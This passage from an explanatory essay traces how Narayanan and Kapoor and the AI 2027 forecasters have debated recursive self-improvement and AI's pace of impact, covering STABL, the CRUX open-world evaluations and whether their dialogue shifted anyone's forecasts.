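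Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed less. In September 2025 they thought the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They acknowledged that if it happened, their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said their framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it.

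*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL on 10 November, the same day that Lifland and colleagues published their forecast. The first item on STABL's research agenda is measuring progress towards AI self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed.

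Their essay charts views by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They put themselves high on both. They write that people who take only the potential seriously often ignore the obstacles and think superintelligence will easily overcome them. They say that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this view.

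If that was meant to include the AI Futures Project, the group would probably deny that it ignores obstacles, though it might accept that it considers them weak. In its 2025 reply, it discussed them at length, granted that factories and robots would face more of them than software, and explained why it expected AI to help overcome them.

### Did the dialogue move anyone?

The *AI 2027* team did not cite any argument from the other camp among the main reasons for their 2026 forecasts. Their medians also moved away from Narayanan and Kapoor's position after the joint article, so writing it clearly didn't start a steady convergence. People don't always know what influenced them, but new measurements explain the changes in these forecasts well enough.

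The dialogue may have had more effect on what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about. Alexander was surprised that their original essay hardly mentioned self-improvement. They admitted that they could have been much more explicit and explained why they didn't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Their answer clarified their view but didn't change it. They later decided to study self-improvement, which could have been because of the exchange or because the rapid progress of AI agents in 2026 gave everyone more reason to study it.

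New evidence doesn't necessarily bring the camps together either, because they can reasonably weigh it differently. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stressed that Anthropic had commissioned METR's report, that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that METR has close ties to the industry. Someone who already expects slow change has grounds to wait for better evidence, but Lifland and colleagues thought the matter too urgent to wait.

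In the joint article, the two sides said they were still working together on measurements that would show which of their two futures was coming. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues launched CRUX in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The project tests AI on long, messy tasks outside the laboratory. In its first experiment, an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with only two errors, one of which a person had to fix. In a later experiment, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

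CRUX is the kind of project the joint article called for. Narayanan is one of its seventeen authors, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027* is. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the rejected papers as a sign that AI can't yet do open-ended research, while Lifland and colleagues base their forecast mainly on the pace of AI research inside Anthropic.
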